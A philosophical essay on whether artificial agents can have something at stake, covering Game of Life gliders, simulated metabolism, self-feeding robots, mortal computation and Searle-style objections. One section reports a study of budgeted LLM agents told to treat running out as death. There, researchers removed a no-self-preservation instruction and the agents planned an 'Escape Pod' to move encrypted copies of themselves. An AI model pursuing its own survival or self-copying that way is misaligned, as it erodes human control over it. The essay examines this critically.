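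The programmers did tune the physics until it produced a cell, as a sceptic can point out, but the episode also supports the view. Whether such a pattern lasts is a fact about its world, and people can get it wrong. The published rules for the 1974 cell did not produce a cell that maintained itself, regardless of what its makers said. The grid agent is different because its programmer can keep it alive by editing one number.

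The self-production is incomplete, however. A real cell has to make its own enzymes, but no process in the model makes the catalyst the ring depends on, and that catalyst never wears out.

### The glider

Conway's Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised around 1970, has a much simpler physics. It is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update together by one local rule. Each cell is on or off and has eight neighbours. An on cell stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on, and otherwise turns off. An off cell turns on if exactly three neighbours are on.

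A glider is a pattern of five cells that travels diagonally across the grid. In the diagram, # marks a cell that is on:

```
start      step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

At every step, two of the glider's five cells go off, two others come on and three stay on. After four steps the original shape is back, one cell further right and one further down. By then, each of the original five cells has gone off at least once. Like Jonas's organism, the glider would not persist if this turnover stopped.

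The glider is also easy to destroy. Switching off the bottom right-hand cell in the starting position leaves no live cells after three steps. Switching off the top cell instead turns the other four into a motionless ring of six cells, also after three steps. The same rule that kept the glider going produces both outcomes, and it refers only to single cells and their neighbours. Gliders don't have to be designed, either. *Self-Reference, Biologic and the Structure of Reproduction* (2015) points out that they often form from a small random scattering of cells.

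Beer and colleagues worked out how a glider maintains itself. They treat what happens at one cell in one step as a process. The cell can come on, go off, stay on or stay off. One process enables another when the state it produces is part of what the other requires. For a glider in any surroundings, they found a network of 352 processes with 5,912 dependencies. All but 32 of the processes belong to a closed loop, in which they enable one another. The other 32 produce "waste" that the glider leaves behind as it moves.

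They derived the glider's viability boundary from this network. They considered every way of filling a patch of 78 cells with a glider at its centre. The glider survives the next step in about 183 trillion of these arrangements and does not in about 144 quadrillion. If each surrounding cell were equally likely to be on or off, a glider would survive the next step about once in 790 tries. It survives far more often in practice because most of the grid is usually empty. Beer and colleagues believe that nobody had previously derived such a boundary for any emergent individual. Gaul later extended the method to a wider family of automata, so it is not specific to Conway's rule.

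### Three kinds of fragility

By precariousness, enactivists mean more than the ability to fall apart, which the glider shares with a sandcastle. Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, divide the concept into systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility, using the glider as their example. They argue that the three differ in which aspects of a system are hardwired and which emerge, since only emergent aspects can disintegrate without upkeep.

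An individual is systemically fragile, or fragile as a whole, if it emerges from a medium and can dissolve back into it. The glider clearly meets this condition. The grid agent does not, because the program has variables for the agent's position and energy whether or not the agent is doing anything.

Processual fragility is a property of the activities that make up the system. Di Paolo and Thompson define a process as precarious if it would stop without the rest of the network. Most processes in a glider meet this definition. For example, a cell turns on only because the glider has put three live cells next to it. But the off cells at the glider's edge would stay off even if the glider vanished, because an empty grid stays empty. Their staying off is therefore precarious only if "staying off beside a glider" counts as a different process from "staying off".

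Conway's rule does not wear out, even where the processes it governs are fragile. An empty cell with exactly three live neighbours always becomes live, however often this has happened before. The enzymes that play the corresponding role in a living cell do wear out. In Beer and Di Paolo's terms, the Game of Life hardwires the ability to act, and only the arrangement emerges.

Thermodynamic fragility is the tendency of anything far from equilibrium to run down unless energy and matter keep flowing through it. Patterns in the ordinary Game of Life lack this fragility, because the game's rule contains no energy, fuel or friction. A glider on an infinite empty grid travels for ever without taking anything in, whereas a bacterium would die in empty surroundings. Jonas thought that value came into the world with need, and although other patterns can destroy a glider, it does not need to take in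 anything to keep going.

The lack of an energy budget also makes it easy for a pattern to count as precarious. *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020) reports Beer's finding that two even simpler patterns meet Maturana and Varela's conditions for autopoiesis. One is the blinker, a row of three cells that flips between horizontal and vertical. The other is the block, a square of four cells that never changes. Each cell of a block has three live neighbours and so stays on. If staying on counts as activity, the block maintains itself at every step and is precarious. Otherwise it is no more precarious than a stone arch. Few enactivists would want to say that something is at stake for a pattern that never changes, which is a reason to require more than systemic fragility.

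### Whether anything is at stake for the glider

Beer and Di Paolo call the glider a toy model, and Beer's *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis* describes it as a toy model of "minimal persistent individuals". Neither description credits it with stakes. Beer's earlier article *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* discusses what a glider can know of its surroundings, but it uses "cognitive domain" in Maturana and Varela's sense, meaning the range of interactions that a thing can undergo without losing its identity. A glider that meets stray live cells may break up, or it may survive as a glider facing another way. The second kind of encounter belongs to its cognitive domain, and the term does not imply that the glider is aware of anything or cares.

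By the definitions used here, the glider has at least part of what constitutive stakes require, because it exists only through its own activity and ends when that activity fails. But it lacks adaptivity. A glider heading for a block ten cells away takes the same next step as one with nothing in front of it, and when the block does affect it, the rule immediately determines the outcome. Beer and colleagues contrast their result with Di Paolo's picture of an organism that senses its limits and changes itself in response. The forager on the grid, by contrast, can detect trouble and act in time, but what it regulates does not hold it together.

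Some researchers are now looking for patterns that do both. *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* (2025) uses environments made only of simple local elements, where an agent's body has to form and withstand disturbance before the agent can do anything. A pattern that changed course because it had begun to break up, and recovered as a result, would be a much stronger candidate than the glider.

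### A bacterium that its own chemistry steers

*A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) describes a simulated bacterium that, unlike the glider, needs food. In its one central reaction, a catalyst turns a material resource and an energy resource into more of the catalyst, plus low-energy waste. The catalyst also degrades, so the reaction dies away unless both resources keep arriving. Egbert and colleagues calculated the reaction rates from the energies they assigned to the chemicals, to keep the invented chemistry consistent with thermodynamics.

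Like the bacterium that Tschantz and colleagues simulated, this one either runs or tumbles, and the more catalyst it contains, the more likely it is to tumble. A well-fed bacterium tumbles so often that it stays in place, while a starving one keeps running until it finds food by chance. It has no food sensor, and nothing else in the program controls its direction.

Egbert and colleagues spread 100 of these bacteria across a square arena and watched where they gathered. In the simplest experiment, the bacteria gathered around the food. In another, they gathered around two kinds of food placed in different corners. Halfway through, the experimenters added a chemical that blocked the digestion of one kind, and the bacteria stopped staying in that corner but remained in the other. Bacteria also moved away from a poison that slowed their metabolism, although they could not detect the poison itself.

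In a further experiment, the value of a food depended on a bacterium's past. The food, on the right of the arena, was useless without a second chemical, which was available only in a strip on the left. Bacteria that had visited the strip gathered at the food, while the others ignored it. This goes well beyond the value modules that Di Paolo criticised, because the food's value depended on whether the bacterium's chemistry could use it, not on a score that someone had assigned.

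The designers still chose how the chemistry affects movement. If they had made the catalyst suppress tumbling instead of causing it, the same bacterium would have moved away from food and settled where it starved. They also note that a simpler reaction in which the catalyst does not help make more of itself would reproduce much of the behaviour. So finding food in this way is not evidence of self-production, even in a model that includes it.

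The bacterium's body does not depend on its metabolism either. The program supplies the membrane, the position and the ability to swim, and swimming consumes nothing. A bacterium with no catalyst left would never tumble, so it would run in a straight line until it reached the wall of the arena. The reaction would have ended, but the body would still be intact. The model also has no definite point of death, because a chemical that decays at a steady rate gets ever closer to zero without reaching it. A bacterium with a trace of catalyst could in principle recover if it ran into food.

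The simulated bacterium has a modelled thermodynamic fragility but a hardwired body, while the glider has the opposite shortcoming. Ikegami and Suzuki's moving cell, whose membrane breaks and heals, comes closer to combining thermodynamic fragility with a body that isn't hardwired. *Enaction-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes a similar extension of the 1974 automaton that moves under a flow of substrate.

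Behaviour that depends only on metabolism also has practical limits. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, found situations in which a basic form of this behaviour could not prolong survival. Basic behaviour that responded only to the surroundings failed in other situations, and a simple switch was enough to combine the two. The limits of metabolism-dependent behaviour make sense because an agent that responds only to its own metabolism cannot react to a danger until the danger has begun to affect it.

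### A Turing machine that has to feed itself

Villalobos and Dewhurst (2017), in *Enactive autonomy in computational systems*, argue that a computer can meet the enactivists' own criteria for autonomy, which they list as closure, self-determination and precariousness. Their example is a Turing machine, the simplest general model of a computer. A head reads one symbol at a time from a tape, and writes, erases or moves along the tape according to a fixed table.

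They explain closure with a thermostat. If its sensor is in one house and its radiator in another, the sensor affects the radiator but not the other way around. If both are in the same house, the warmed air affects the sensor, which closes the circuit. A Turing machine closes its circuit through the tape, because what the head writes and where it moves determine what it reads next. Thompson and other enactivists describe the nervous system as a closed loop of the same kind.

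For self-determination, Villalobos and Dewhurst use Maturana's idea that outside events only trigger changes in a system, while the system's own structure determines what the changes are. A "0" on the tape triggers the machine to write a "1" only because of how the machine is configured, and a differently configured machine would respond to the same "0" in another way.

These two steps apply to too many systems. Maturana held that structure determines what happens in every physical system, and his examples included a tape recorder. If thermostats and tape recorders count as closed and self-determining, precariousness must be nearly all that separates a living thing from an appliance. Villalobos and Dewhurst report that enactivists added precariousness partly because abstract models such as cellular automata can be closed.

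To meet the third criterion, they imagine a mobile Turing machine that runs on chemical energy and computes how to find more of it. The computations and the energy supply would depend on each other. They claim only that this machine would have "at least some degree" of precariousness, "or something close to that", and leave open whether it would have norms and purposes of its own.

A strict enactivist can reply that the machine would be intact when its fuel ran out, like Froese and Ziemke's robot with a flat battery. The computing would have stopped, but the head, tape and table of rules would be ready to start again. Villalobos and Dewhurst could answer that the autonomous system is the activity, not the hardware. This answer has the same weakness as the defence of habits as patterns that keep themselves going, because the activity depends on parts it does nothing to maintain. Di Paolo and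 Thompson's definition excludes a process that outside support would keep going without the network. It doesn't exclude the machine's computing, because nothing else would fetch the fuel, but the tape and table of rules would last without any computing.

Villalobos and Dewhurst argue that computing does not prevent a system from being autonomous. Even if their argument works, it does not establish that anything is at stake inside a simulation, because they write throughout about physically built machines, and their forager burns real fuel.

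### Whether the observer picks out the pattern

The Game of Life program updates cells and has no record of gliders. If a glider exists only because an observer groups five cells together, then nothing in the grid ceases to exist when the glider breaks up, and the observer just stops finding the grouping useful.

An observer can group any five live cells, but most groupings do not behave like a glider. Five cells scattered across the grid do not enable one another's next states, and nobody could calculate what would keep them together. Beer and colleagues' network provides a criterion that does not depend on what an observer notices, because a process belongs to the glider only if it is part of the closed loop. They could recover the glider's shape from the list of dependencies alone. People also have to distinguish a bacterium from the molecules around it, and that does not make its death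 a matter of opinion. Whether cells in a computer's memory are as real as molecules is part of the dispute over simulating and realising.

How long a pattern lasts depends partly on which definition of identity the observer chooses. Suppose a glider hits debris and breaks up, and a few steps later the remains happen to form a glider again. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) draws from Beer's work an account of identity on which the first glider is gone for good, because an interruption of closure ends the individual even if closure returns. The paper also considers two looser definitions, under which an individual survives as long as it has the potential for closure or as long as any closure persists. The cells go on and off in the same order under all three definitions, but the number of deaths may differ. Biologists face a similar choice over a dried tardigrade, so if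 this freedom is a reason to deny that the glider is precarious in its own right, it is to some extent a reason to deny it of the tardigrade too.

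## The view that the agent must be able to lose something outside the simulation

On an intermediate view, an agent has something at stake only when the quantity it regulates tracks something that can really run out or break, such as a battery, a skin or a bank balance. An energy counter is not enough, because when a simulated bacterium starves or a glider in the Game of Life breaks up, the computer keeps working and only the numbers in its memory change. Unlike strict enactivism, this view does not require the agent to produce itself.

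The grid agent needs only a small change to meet this requirement. Suppose the program runs on a laptop with 10 minutes of charge, and the agent's energy is that charge instead of a stored number. Each step takes a minute, and reaching food switches on a charger until it has added 5 minutes of charge. Deleting the line of code that ends the run at zero would no longer keep the agent running, because the laptop would shut down anyway. Unlike the energy counter, the charge also powers the program that chooses the agent's moves. But the laptop's owner would plug it back in, not think it had died.

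### Robots that are easy to damage

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) proposed making robots more vulnerable, although engineers usually protect them by making them tougher. The two neuroscientists thought that to care about what it does, a machine would need its own goal of preserving itself. A robot with a metal shell has little use for that goal. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they reasoned that a robot does not have to look after itself while people keep its wires connected and its temperature suitable.

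Man and Damasio proposed building the robot from soft materials with electronic sensors embedded in them. A cut in the skin could threaten the parts underneath, and the robot would detect the cut and start a repair. They expected such a robot to find ways of protecting itself that nobody had programmed, and to have equivalents of feelings, meaning internal signals about the state of its body that guide what it does next.

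A soft skin answers one enactivist complaint, because the robot's construction determines how deep a cut is fatal, without anyone having to write a rule. It is much less clear that such a robot would feel anything. A car with pressure sensors in its tyres also detects damage to a soft, vulnerable part, and a designer could add a pump to reinflate the tyre, but few people would conclude that the car felt anything. Man and Damasio proposed a class of machines but did not report on an actual one, so there was no behaviour to weigh against this doubt.

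Three years later, Man and Damasio tried the idea in software with Hartmut Neven of Google. In *Need is All You Need* (2022), they criticise earlier simulated agents, including Di Paolo's light-seeking robots, for regulating values that a designer had merely labelled "homeostatic". In their view, those agents' actions never put their own functioning at risk.

Their alternative is a neural network that reads handwritten digits. Its learning rate determines how much each example changes its connections. "Ingesting" a digit from 0 to 4 lowers that rate, and ingesting one from 5 to 9 raises it. The network decides whether to ingest a digit on, for example, every hundredth image. It tries both resulting learning rates on recent images and keeps the one that gives more accurate answers. Meanwhile, the researchers kept picking two digits at random and swapping their labels, so that pictures of a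 0 might suddenly count as 9s.

Without swaps, an ordinary network with a constant learning rate did slightly better than the self-regulating network. With a swap every 100 images, the ordinary network fell almost to the level of guessing, while the self-regulating network kept improving. The design has one advantage over the simulated animals of Yoshida and colleagues, whose nutrients did not power their legs. Here the regulated quantity affects the network's ability to learn, and so its ability to regulate that quantity.

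The danger to the network is smaller than it sounds. Man and colleagues say that misreading a digit is hazardous because the network then mispredicts the digit's effect. In their pseudocode, however, the learning rate changes by whatever the network predicted. If the network misclassifies a 9 as a 4 and ingests it, the rate falls as predicted, although a 9 is supposed to raise it. They did not compare the network with standard methods of adjusting learning rates, so its success may be due to good adjustment rather than to vulnerability. A programmer can also restore the rate by typing in a number.

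### Robots that feed themselves

*AGI Needs Hunger*, a 2026 position paper, argues that real agency requires "artificial hunger", an internal pressure that comes from scarce energy. Robots with something like it have existed for two decades. One is EcoBot-II, which Froese and Ziemke discussed. Its builders in Bristol powered it with fuel cells containing bacteria from sewage sludge, which release electrons as they digest food. In *Energetically autonomous robots* (2006), Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues report testing sugar, fruit and dead flies as fuel. In endurance tests the robot ran for 12 days, moving towards light, measuring the temperature and sending a radio report about every 14 minutes.

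Its successor collected its own food and water and expelled its waste, which, according to Scientific American, would otherwise have poisoned the microbes. Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues report in *EcoBot-III* (2010) that the robot ran for seven days until a mechanical failure required human help. It was slow and used about one per cent of the chemical energy in its food, according to Popular Science's *Self-Sustaining Robot Equipped with New Artificial Gut Eats, and Excretes* (2010).

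An EcoBot has something to lose that a robot with an ordinary battery does not. If its microbes starve, they die, and recharging can't revive them, so someone has to put in a new culture. But the way EcoBot-III's run ended shows the limits of feeding. The robot could turn food into current but not into a replacement for a broken part, so in Jonas's terms its food was still mostly fuel.

Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues (2009), in *Artificial symbiosis in EcoBots*, define energetic autonomy as a robot's ability to stay viable for long periods without running up an irrecoverable debt in any vital resource. They expressly exclude any need to reproduce. One of their examples is NASA's solar-powered Mars rover Spirit, whose later failure fits the definition well. Spirit got stuck in soft ground in 2009 and could not tilt its solar panels towards the low winter sun. It stopped communicating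 in March 2010. NASA's engineers thought that it had probably lacked the power to run its heaters, and that the cold had damaged its electronics.

Froese and Ziemke's robot was still the same robot when its battery was flat. The Mars rover Spirit was probably damaged when it lost power, because it needed energy to keep its parts from breaking as well as to move. Spirit is a real example of a machine that was destroyed because it failed to get energy, without a programmer having written a rule that this should happen.

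The intermediate view implies that a simulated Spirit would have had nothing at stake, even if it had made exactly the same moves. In *Grounding motivation in energy autonomy*, Lowe, Montebelli and colleagues, several of whom built the EcoBots, studied a simulated robot whose behaviour was constrained by an artificial metabolism. If a physical robot behaved the same way, an onlooker could not tell from behaviour which of the two could lose anything. Anyone who holds the intermediate view must therefore accept that stakes can differ even when behaviour is the same.

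### Knowledge that dies with the hardware

If a physical robot is wrecked, its program can survive in a backup. In 2022, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton described a kind of computing for which no backup would be useful, in an explanation quoted in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024). Ordinary software is "immortal" because a copy runs equally well on another machine of the right type. But a system could learn to exploit the peculiarities of one piece of hardware, including ones its makers never measured. What it learned would be useless on any other hardware, so "it dies with the hardware".

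A connection set to 0.5 might pass 48 per cent of a signal on one analogue chip and 55 per cent on another from the same factory, and thousands of other connections would differ by other amounts. Training gives the first chip values that work despite its flaws, or even because of them. Copying those values to the second chip would produce different and probably worse behaviour.

Kleiner distinguishes two readings of Hinton's idea. On the first, the chip runs an ordinary computation that outsiders do not fully know. Anyone who measured the chip precisely enough could copy what it had learned, so its mortality would depend on the quality of people's instruments. That seems a poor basis for saying that the chip itself has something to lose. On the second, the computation uses properties of the hardware that no standard computation has, so the obstacle to copying would be more than a lack of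 precise measurements. Kleiner acknowledges that nobody has yet fully defined such a computation.

Kleiner also connects mortality with experience, and so with felt stakes. He argues that if consciousness is a computation, and some animal that nobody could program is conscious, then consciousness must be a mortal computation. He reasons that any system carrying out an ordinary program must also be able to carry out the program's basic instructions. This is doubtful, since a mechanical adding machine cannot run programs but does sums that a program can do. Kleiner leaves open whether ordinary computers could realise a mortal computation.

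Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, turn Hinton's idea into a programme for building machines. They do this partly to save energy. Moving data between a computer's memory and its processor takes nearly 100 times as much power as the arithmetic, and a machine that computes inside its memory avoids most of this energy use. They also think that intelligence is closely connected to a system's survival in surroundings that could destroy it. Besides hardware that nobody can copy, their mortal computer therefore has a boundary, states it must stay near in order to persist, and something like a metabolism that keeps it near them. It also infers, learns and changes its structure in ways that keep its free energy low.

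An agent needs more than mortality to have something at stake. A china vase is also lost permanently when it breaks, but nothing is at stake for the vase. Mortality makes a loss permanent without giving the system any part in preventing it.

Some proponents of this view count Ashby's Homeostat as a mortal computer, but it learned only a combination of switch settings, which an assistant could have written down and restored after a power cut. Another of their examples fits better, a device that the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask built in the 1950s. He passed current between electrodes in an acidic solution, and threads of iron grew between them. Threads that carried no current dissolved. Over time the threads joined into larger structures that broke down more slowly, and when Pask rewarded certain responses with current, they grew into a crude sensor for sound. The device had no file to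 save, and its structure lasted only while current ran through it. However, Pask supplied the current and decided which responses to reward.

### Six agents with a budget

An agent can also run out of money. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) gave six agents access to the open internet, lasting memories, software tools and the means to take payments. Each agent ran on a language model, a program that generates text, and paid for each call to the model from a budget. The researchers assigned no task and treated an exhausted budget as "operational death".

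An early agent woke every 5 minutes, at a cost of a few cents each time, and spent most of its daily budget on waking and going back to sleep. At 3 cents per waking, this would cost $8.64 a day. After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent named itself sami and rewrote the file that describes who it is, adding a greeting to the next self that would wake and read it. Later the agents could set the interval themselves.

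No agent earned enough to keep running after the initial balance of 600 dollars was spent. From 9 May, the researchers kept the agents going with a basic income of 15 dollars a day. In mid-June a stranger paid 5 dollars, a third of the daily basic income, for a book of sami's essays. This was the first money that any of the agents had earned independently.

Masumori and colleagues give two reasons for the shortfall. First, the internet offers agents few ways to earn, since websites ask for phone numbers and proof that the user is human. Second, the researchers found that language models are much worse at finding problems whose solutions would keep them running than at solving problems they are given. One agent, uro, composed more than a thousand pieces of music.

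The researchers openly report that they opened accounts, repaired failures, made changes that the agents asked for, and kept adding parts to the system while it ran. The agents could also find out that they were part of an artificial-life project. The most serious difficulty is that the researchers changed the agents' instructions. The platform on which they built OpenLife included a statement that its agents had no independent goals and should not pursue self-preservation. In late April the researchers removed this statement, told the agents that they were artificial life living in the real world, and relabelled "Assistant" and "User" in their records as "Self" and "Other". The agents' unprompted messages then increased steeply, and Masumori and colleagues admit that they cannot separate the effect of the new wording from anything that emerged by itself.

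An agent told that it is alive may talk about survival just because it is following its instructions. *OpenLife* also had no comparison group with unlimited funds, so nobody can say how much the threat of running out contributed. The study is better evidence that researchers can build such a system than that budgets make agents care about anything. Masumori and colleagues do not claim to have created life or autopoiesis.

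How real the threat was depends on the agent. Five of the six used models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which would cut off access if nobody paid, regardless of the researchers' rules. The sixth, nyx, used a model on a local machine with no per-call charge, so its budget may have been closer to an energy counter. For all six, the researchers chose the limit of 600 dollars and waived it when it came to matter. The waiver alone does not make the threat unreal, since a dog still needs food even if its owner feeds it without expecting any work in return. But the dog would need food whatever its owner decided, while the agents' limit existed only because the researchers set it.

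### Objections from the battery and the disk

Roboticists often call a robot autonomous because it can recharge or power itself. Di Paolo and Iizuka deny that this makes it autonomous in the way a living thing is. They argue that if a designer has fully specified what a system is, and the system cannot regenerate itself by its own actions, it can only follow its design, however adaptable it looks. Charging the laptop that runs the grid, for example, keeps it on but repairs nothing, and each charge wears the battery out a little.

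A defender of the intermediate view can reply that it never required self-production. But if regulating something that can break is enough, many ordinary machines have something at stake. A laptop, for example, measures the temperature of its processor and slows the processor down when it gets too hot, and enough heat would damage it. The defender can accept that the laptop has something at stake and add that it has very little. To exclude the laptop, the defender would have to require that a machine's activity maintain more of the machine, which leads back towards self-production.

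The other objection is that a program without funds remains intact on disk. Sami's memories, rules of conduct and description of itself are all files. If someone paid its bills a year later, it could carry on from them, provided the company still offered the model. The agents also planned for the loss of a machine, with a scheme they called the Escape Pod. Once the group confirmed that an agent's host had failed, an encrypted copy of the agent could move elsewhere. Such resets and copies raise the question of whether any program dies when its run ends.

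If Sami went a year without funds, its accounts would lapse, and the other agents, whose signatures vouch for it as a continuing peer, might no longer recognise it. No backup could restore its standing with them. But a shop that closes for a year also loses customers without ceasing to exist.

The objection about the disk doesn't apply to mortal computation, because no file would preserve what the machine had learned. The objection about the battery still does, because a chip with unique knowledge may do nothing to maintain itself. Man and Damasio's soft robot would repair part of its own body, but the objection about the disk applies to it because its owner could save its program.

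### Whether dependence comes in degrees

The best reply to both objections is that living things are not wholly self-made either. Most mammals make their own vitamin C, but humans have to eat it, and nobody thinks humans have less at stake as a result. Masumori and colleagues accordingly treat lifelike autonomy as a matter of degree. Ororbia and Friston divide mortal computers into homeostatic ones, which keep essential variables within limits, allostatic ones, which can also adjust before a need arises, and autopoietic ones, which repair and replicate themselves. Di Paolo and Iizuka are stricter about full autonomy, but they still think robots can approach aspects of it as designers specify less of the result.

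The three classes do not form a single scale, however. A Homeostat could get better at controlling its needles without coming any closer to repairing itself. The vitamin example also supports the strict enactivist more than it first appears to. People need vitamin C because their bodies use it to keep rebuilding connective tissue, which otherwise fails. Sami's money does pay for some rebuilding, since sami rewrites the files that shape its next waking, but those files would not decay if sami stopped rewriting them.

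One way to make the reply precise is to compare what would remain of each system a few months after its activity stopped. A mouse that stops feeding dies within days. The microbes in an EcoBot would eventually starve, leaving a robot that needs a new culture. Sami would have the same files and some lapsed accounts, and the laptop with the grid would only need recharging. By this measure an EcoBot depends on its own activity more than sami does, although sami has written and sold a book and an EcoBot can do little except move slowly towards a light and report the temperature.

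## Whether a simulated metabolism is a metabolism or a description of one

Anyone who insists on a loss outside the simulation assumes that a loss inside it doesn't count. The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known reason for this assumption in 1980, while arguing that running a program is not enough for understanding a language. He pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody drenched. By the same reasoning, simulated digestion nourishes nobody, and a simulated bacterium that runs out of sugar has not starved.

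### Storms, sums and clocks

Searle's reasoning does not apply to everything a computer does. Denis (2026) gives two counterexamples in *Conversing with a Conversational Agent*: a computer that multiplies two numbers really calculates, and a chess program really plays chess. Evolution may be a third. *Models, simulations, instantiations, and evidence* (2007) examines when a virtual version of a process becomes another instance of it, using programs that implement Darwin's mechanism. In some of these, strings of code copy themselves with occasional errors, and the better copiers become more common. This seems to be actual natural selection, but rain has to be made of water. We can therefore conclude little about metabolism from the storm example until someone shows that metabolism is more like rain than like multiplication.

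In 1989, the theoretical biologist Howard Pattee distinguished simulations from realisations. He defined a simulation as a mapping from a system's observable aspects to "corresponding symbolic elements" (quoted in Hubert, *simulation*). A realisation is a functional replacement, which people judge by how well it does the job. A program that models every gear of a grandfather clock at a tenth of its real speed is an excellent simulation, but it doesn't keep time. A phone is a realisation of a clock because it tells the time, even though it doesn't simulate any gears.

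On this test, whether a simulated metabolism counts as a metabolism depends on what metabolism's function is. If the function is to build a physical body and keep it running, no program performs it. If the function is to maintain a pattern in whatever medium it occupies, a simulated cell that repairs its own membrane performs it, but an energy counter does not.

Pattee's readers disagree about whether he accepted the idea of a living simulation. The philosopher Mark Bedau cites him as someone who ridiculed it, while Olson (1997), in *The Ontological Basis of Strong Artificial Life*, lists him among its guarded supporters. Both readings could arise from the views attributed to him in lecture notes for Binghamton University's *Evolutionary Systems and Biologically Inspired Computing* (2024). Pattee held that no simulation is a realisation, however good it is, but he also proposed that artificial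 organisms might count as realisations if they could perform measurements by sorting their surroundings into categories. The grid agent distinguishes food from empty cells, but the programmer supplied both categories, and the program gives the agent the type of the next cell. A pattern that came to respond differently to two kinds of debris, without being programmed to, would have a better claim to be performing measurements.

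### Virtual life and synthetic life

Christopher Langton, the computer scientist who did most to establish artificial life as a field, thought life was a property of how matter is organised, not of the matter itself. He hoped to build computer models so lifelike that they would be alive. His position resembles functionalism, the view in the philosophy of mind that a state is a pain or a belief because of the role it plays, whatever it is made of.

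Sober (1992) remarked in *Learning from functionalism* that a computer can calculate how a bridge will respond to stress without being a bridge. This example shows a gap in one common argument for Langton's position. Engineers can build bridges from stone, steel or rope, so being a bridge does not depend on any one material. But it doesn't follow that they can build one from numbers, because a bridge has to hold people up.

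The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad accepted that living things could be made of unfamiliar materials. In *Artificial Life* (1993), he distinguished synthetic life, which interacts physically with the world, from virtual life, which is purely computational, and he developed the distinction in *Levels of Functional Equivalence in Reverse Bioengineering* (1994). If people built animals that could eat wild species, be eaten by them and reproduce among them, he saw no basis for denying that they were alive. But he argued that a virtual animal could no more be alive than a virtual forest fire could be hot.

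Langton challenged Harnad on this. He asked Harnad to suppose that a computer simulated the conditions in which life began, and that the simulation went on to evolve bacteria, mammals and eventually Langton and Harnad having that same conversation. If every property of the real biosphere had a counterpart in the computer, Langton asked, what would be missing? Harnad granted that such a simulation was possible in principle. He replied that the computer would still contain only symbols that people could interpret as living things, whereas a real bacterium is alive whether or not anyone interprets it that way.

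The grid program illustrates his point. The same code could model a shopkeeper who starts with $10, pays $1 a day in rent, takes $5 from each customer and closes down at zero. Nothing in the run makes it about food instead of money. But on either reading, a number falls and an activity that depends on it stops. That seems to happen whether or not anyone interprets the program, and Langton could say that life is a far richer structure of the same general kind.

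Evan Thompson's writing on symbol grounding bears on this reply. He asks what determines even the formal description of a physical system, before anyone gives the symbols a meaning. Engineers decide which voltage counts as a 1 and which as a 0, and they could swap the labels. But relabelling would not change which voltages cause which others, so at least some of the structure belongs to the machine.

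In Langton's own wording, the important thing is the organisation of *matter*. A reader commenting on *Against functionalism*, an online dialogue, concedes that simulated momentum moves nothing, but argues that this refutes only functionalists who think an abstract pattern is enough. Other functionalists can require a physical system that is really organised in the right way.

On that stricter version, the answer depends on how the matter in the computer is organised. When a simulated cell makes a new piece of membrane, the memory chip changes the charge in a few components that existed beforehand and will still exist after the membrane breaks up. No part of the chip makes another part, so the simulated cell's physical organisation is quite unlike a real cell's. Langton's defender can answer that enzymes don't make atoms either. They rearrange existing atoms, and a membrane molecule is one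 such arrangement. That is a good answer, but a real cell powers the rearranging with energy from its food, while the simulated cell uses energy from the wall socket.

### Boden's three senses of metabolism

Energy is central to Boden's account of metabolism in *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (1998). She distinguishes three senses of the word, each stricter than the last, and asks which a virtual creature could satisfy.

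In the weakest sense, a thing metabolises if it needs energy to exist and persist. Everything that runs on a computer qualifies. The 1999 journal version of Boden's paper describes virtual creatures as existing physically in the computer's electronics without having bodies. If someone cut the power, they would be gone. The grid agent meets this definition, but so does a spreadsheet, and so would an agent with no energy counter.

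In the second sense, an individual has its own supply of energy and uses it up by being active. Boden's example is a pair of wheeled robots called Elmer and Elsie, which the neurologist William Grey Walter built around the middle of the twentieth century. They crawled about on battery power and interrupted other activities to recharge. The grid agent's 10 units resemble a supply of this kind. Some programs give an animal separate allowances for different activities, so that it can have energy left for mating but none for fighting. Boden objects that these allowances are not energy, and the grid agent's counter likewise doesn't measure any stored energy.

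Biologists normally use the strictest sense of metabolism, in which an organism spends energy on building and maintaining its body as well as on behaving. It takes in matter to make its parts, exchanges energy with its surroundings and usually stores some for later. The grid agent's energy counter does not even describe a metabolism of this kind, because the agent's body needs no upkeep.

Boden also considers a simulated cell, Milan Zeleny's version of the 1974 model in which links form a self-repairing membrane. It passes the weakest test for the same reason as the spreadsheet. It does worse than the grid agent on the second test, since its rules don't track energy and its links bond and break without using any. It comes closest on the third, but it models only the half that concerns material. Boden accepts that the simulated cell is autopoietic in an abstract sense but denies that it is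 alive, because its self-production does not take place in physical space.

Adding more chemistry to the model would not change Boden's verdict. In the 1990s computer game *Creatures*, players raised furry animals called norns, whose simulated bodies contained 255 chemicals. These took part in reactions representing glucose use, the effects of poisons and antibody production. The game's main designer considered norns a primitive form of life, and some players mourned them. Boden replied that there was "no actual glucose, and no actual metabolism".

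Her conclusion follows from the requirement that metabolism be physical, which she builds into the strictest sense of the term. She argues that the only reason to drop this requirement is functionalism about life, which assumes the point at issue, but Langton could reply that her requirement assumes it too. She adds that advances in biochemistry have strengthened the ordinary belief that life needs metabolism. But biochemists have examined only life on Earth, and, as *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* observes, that gives us a single instance to generalise from. Chu and Ho (2007), in *Computational Realizations of Living Systems*, judged that nobody had produced either a convincing living program or a hard argument against one.

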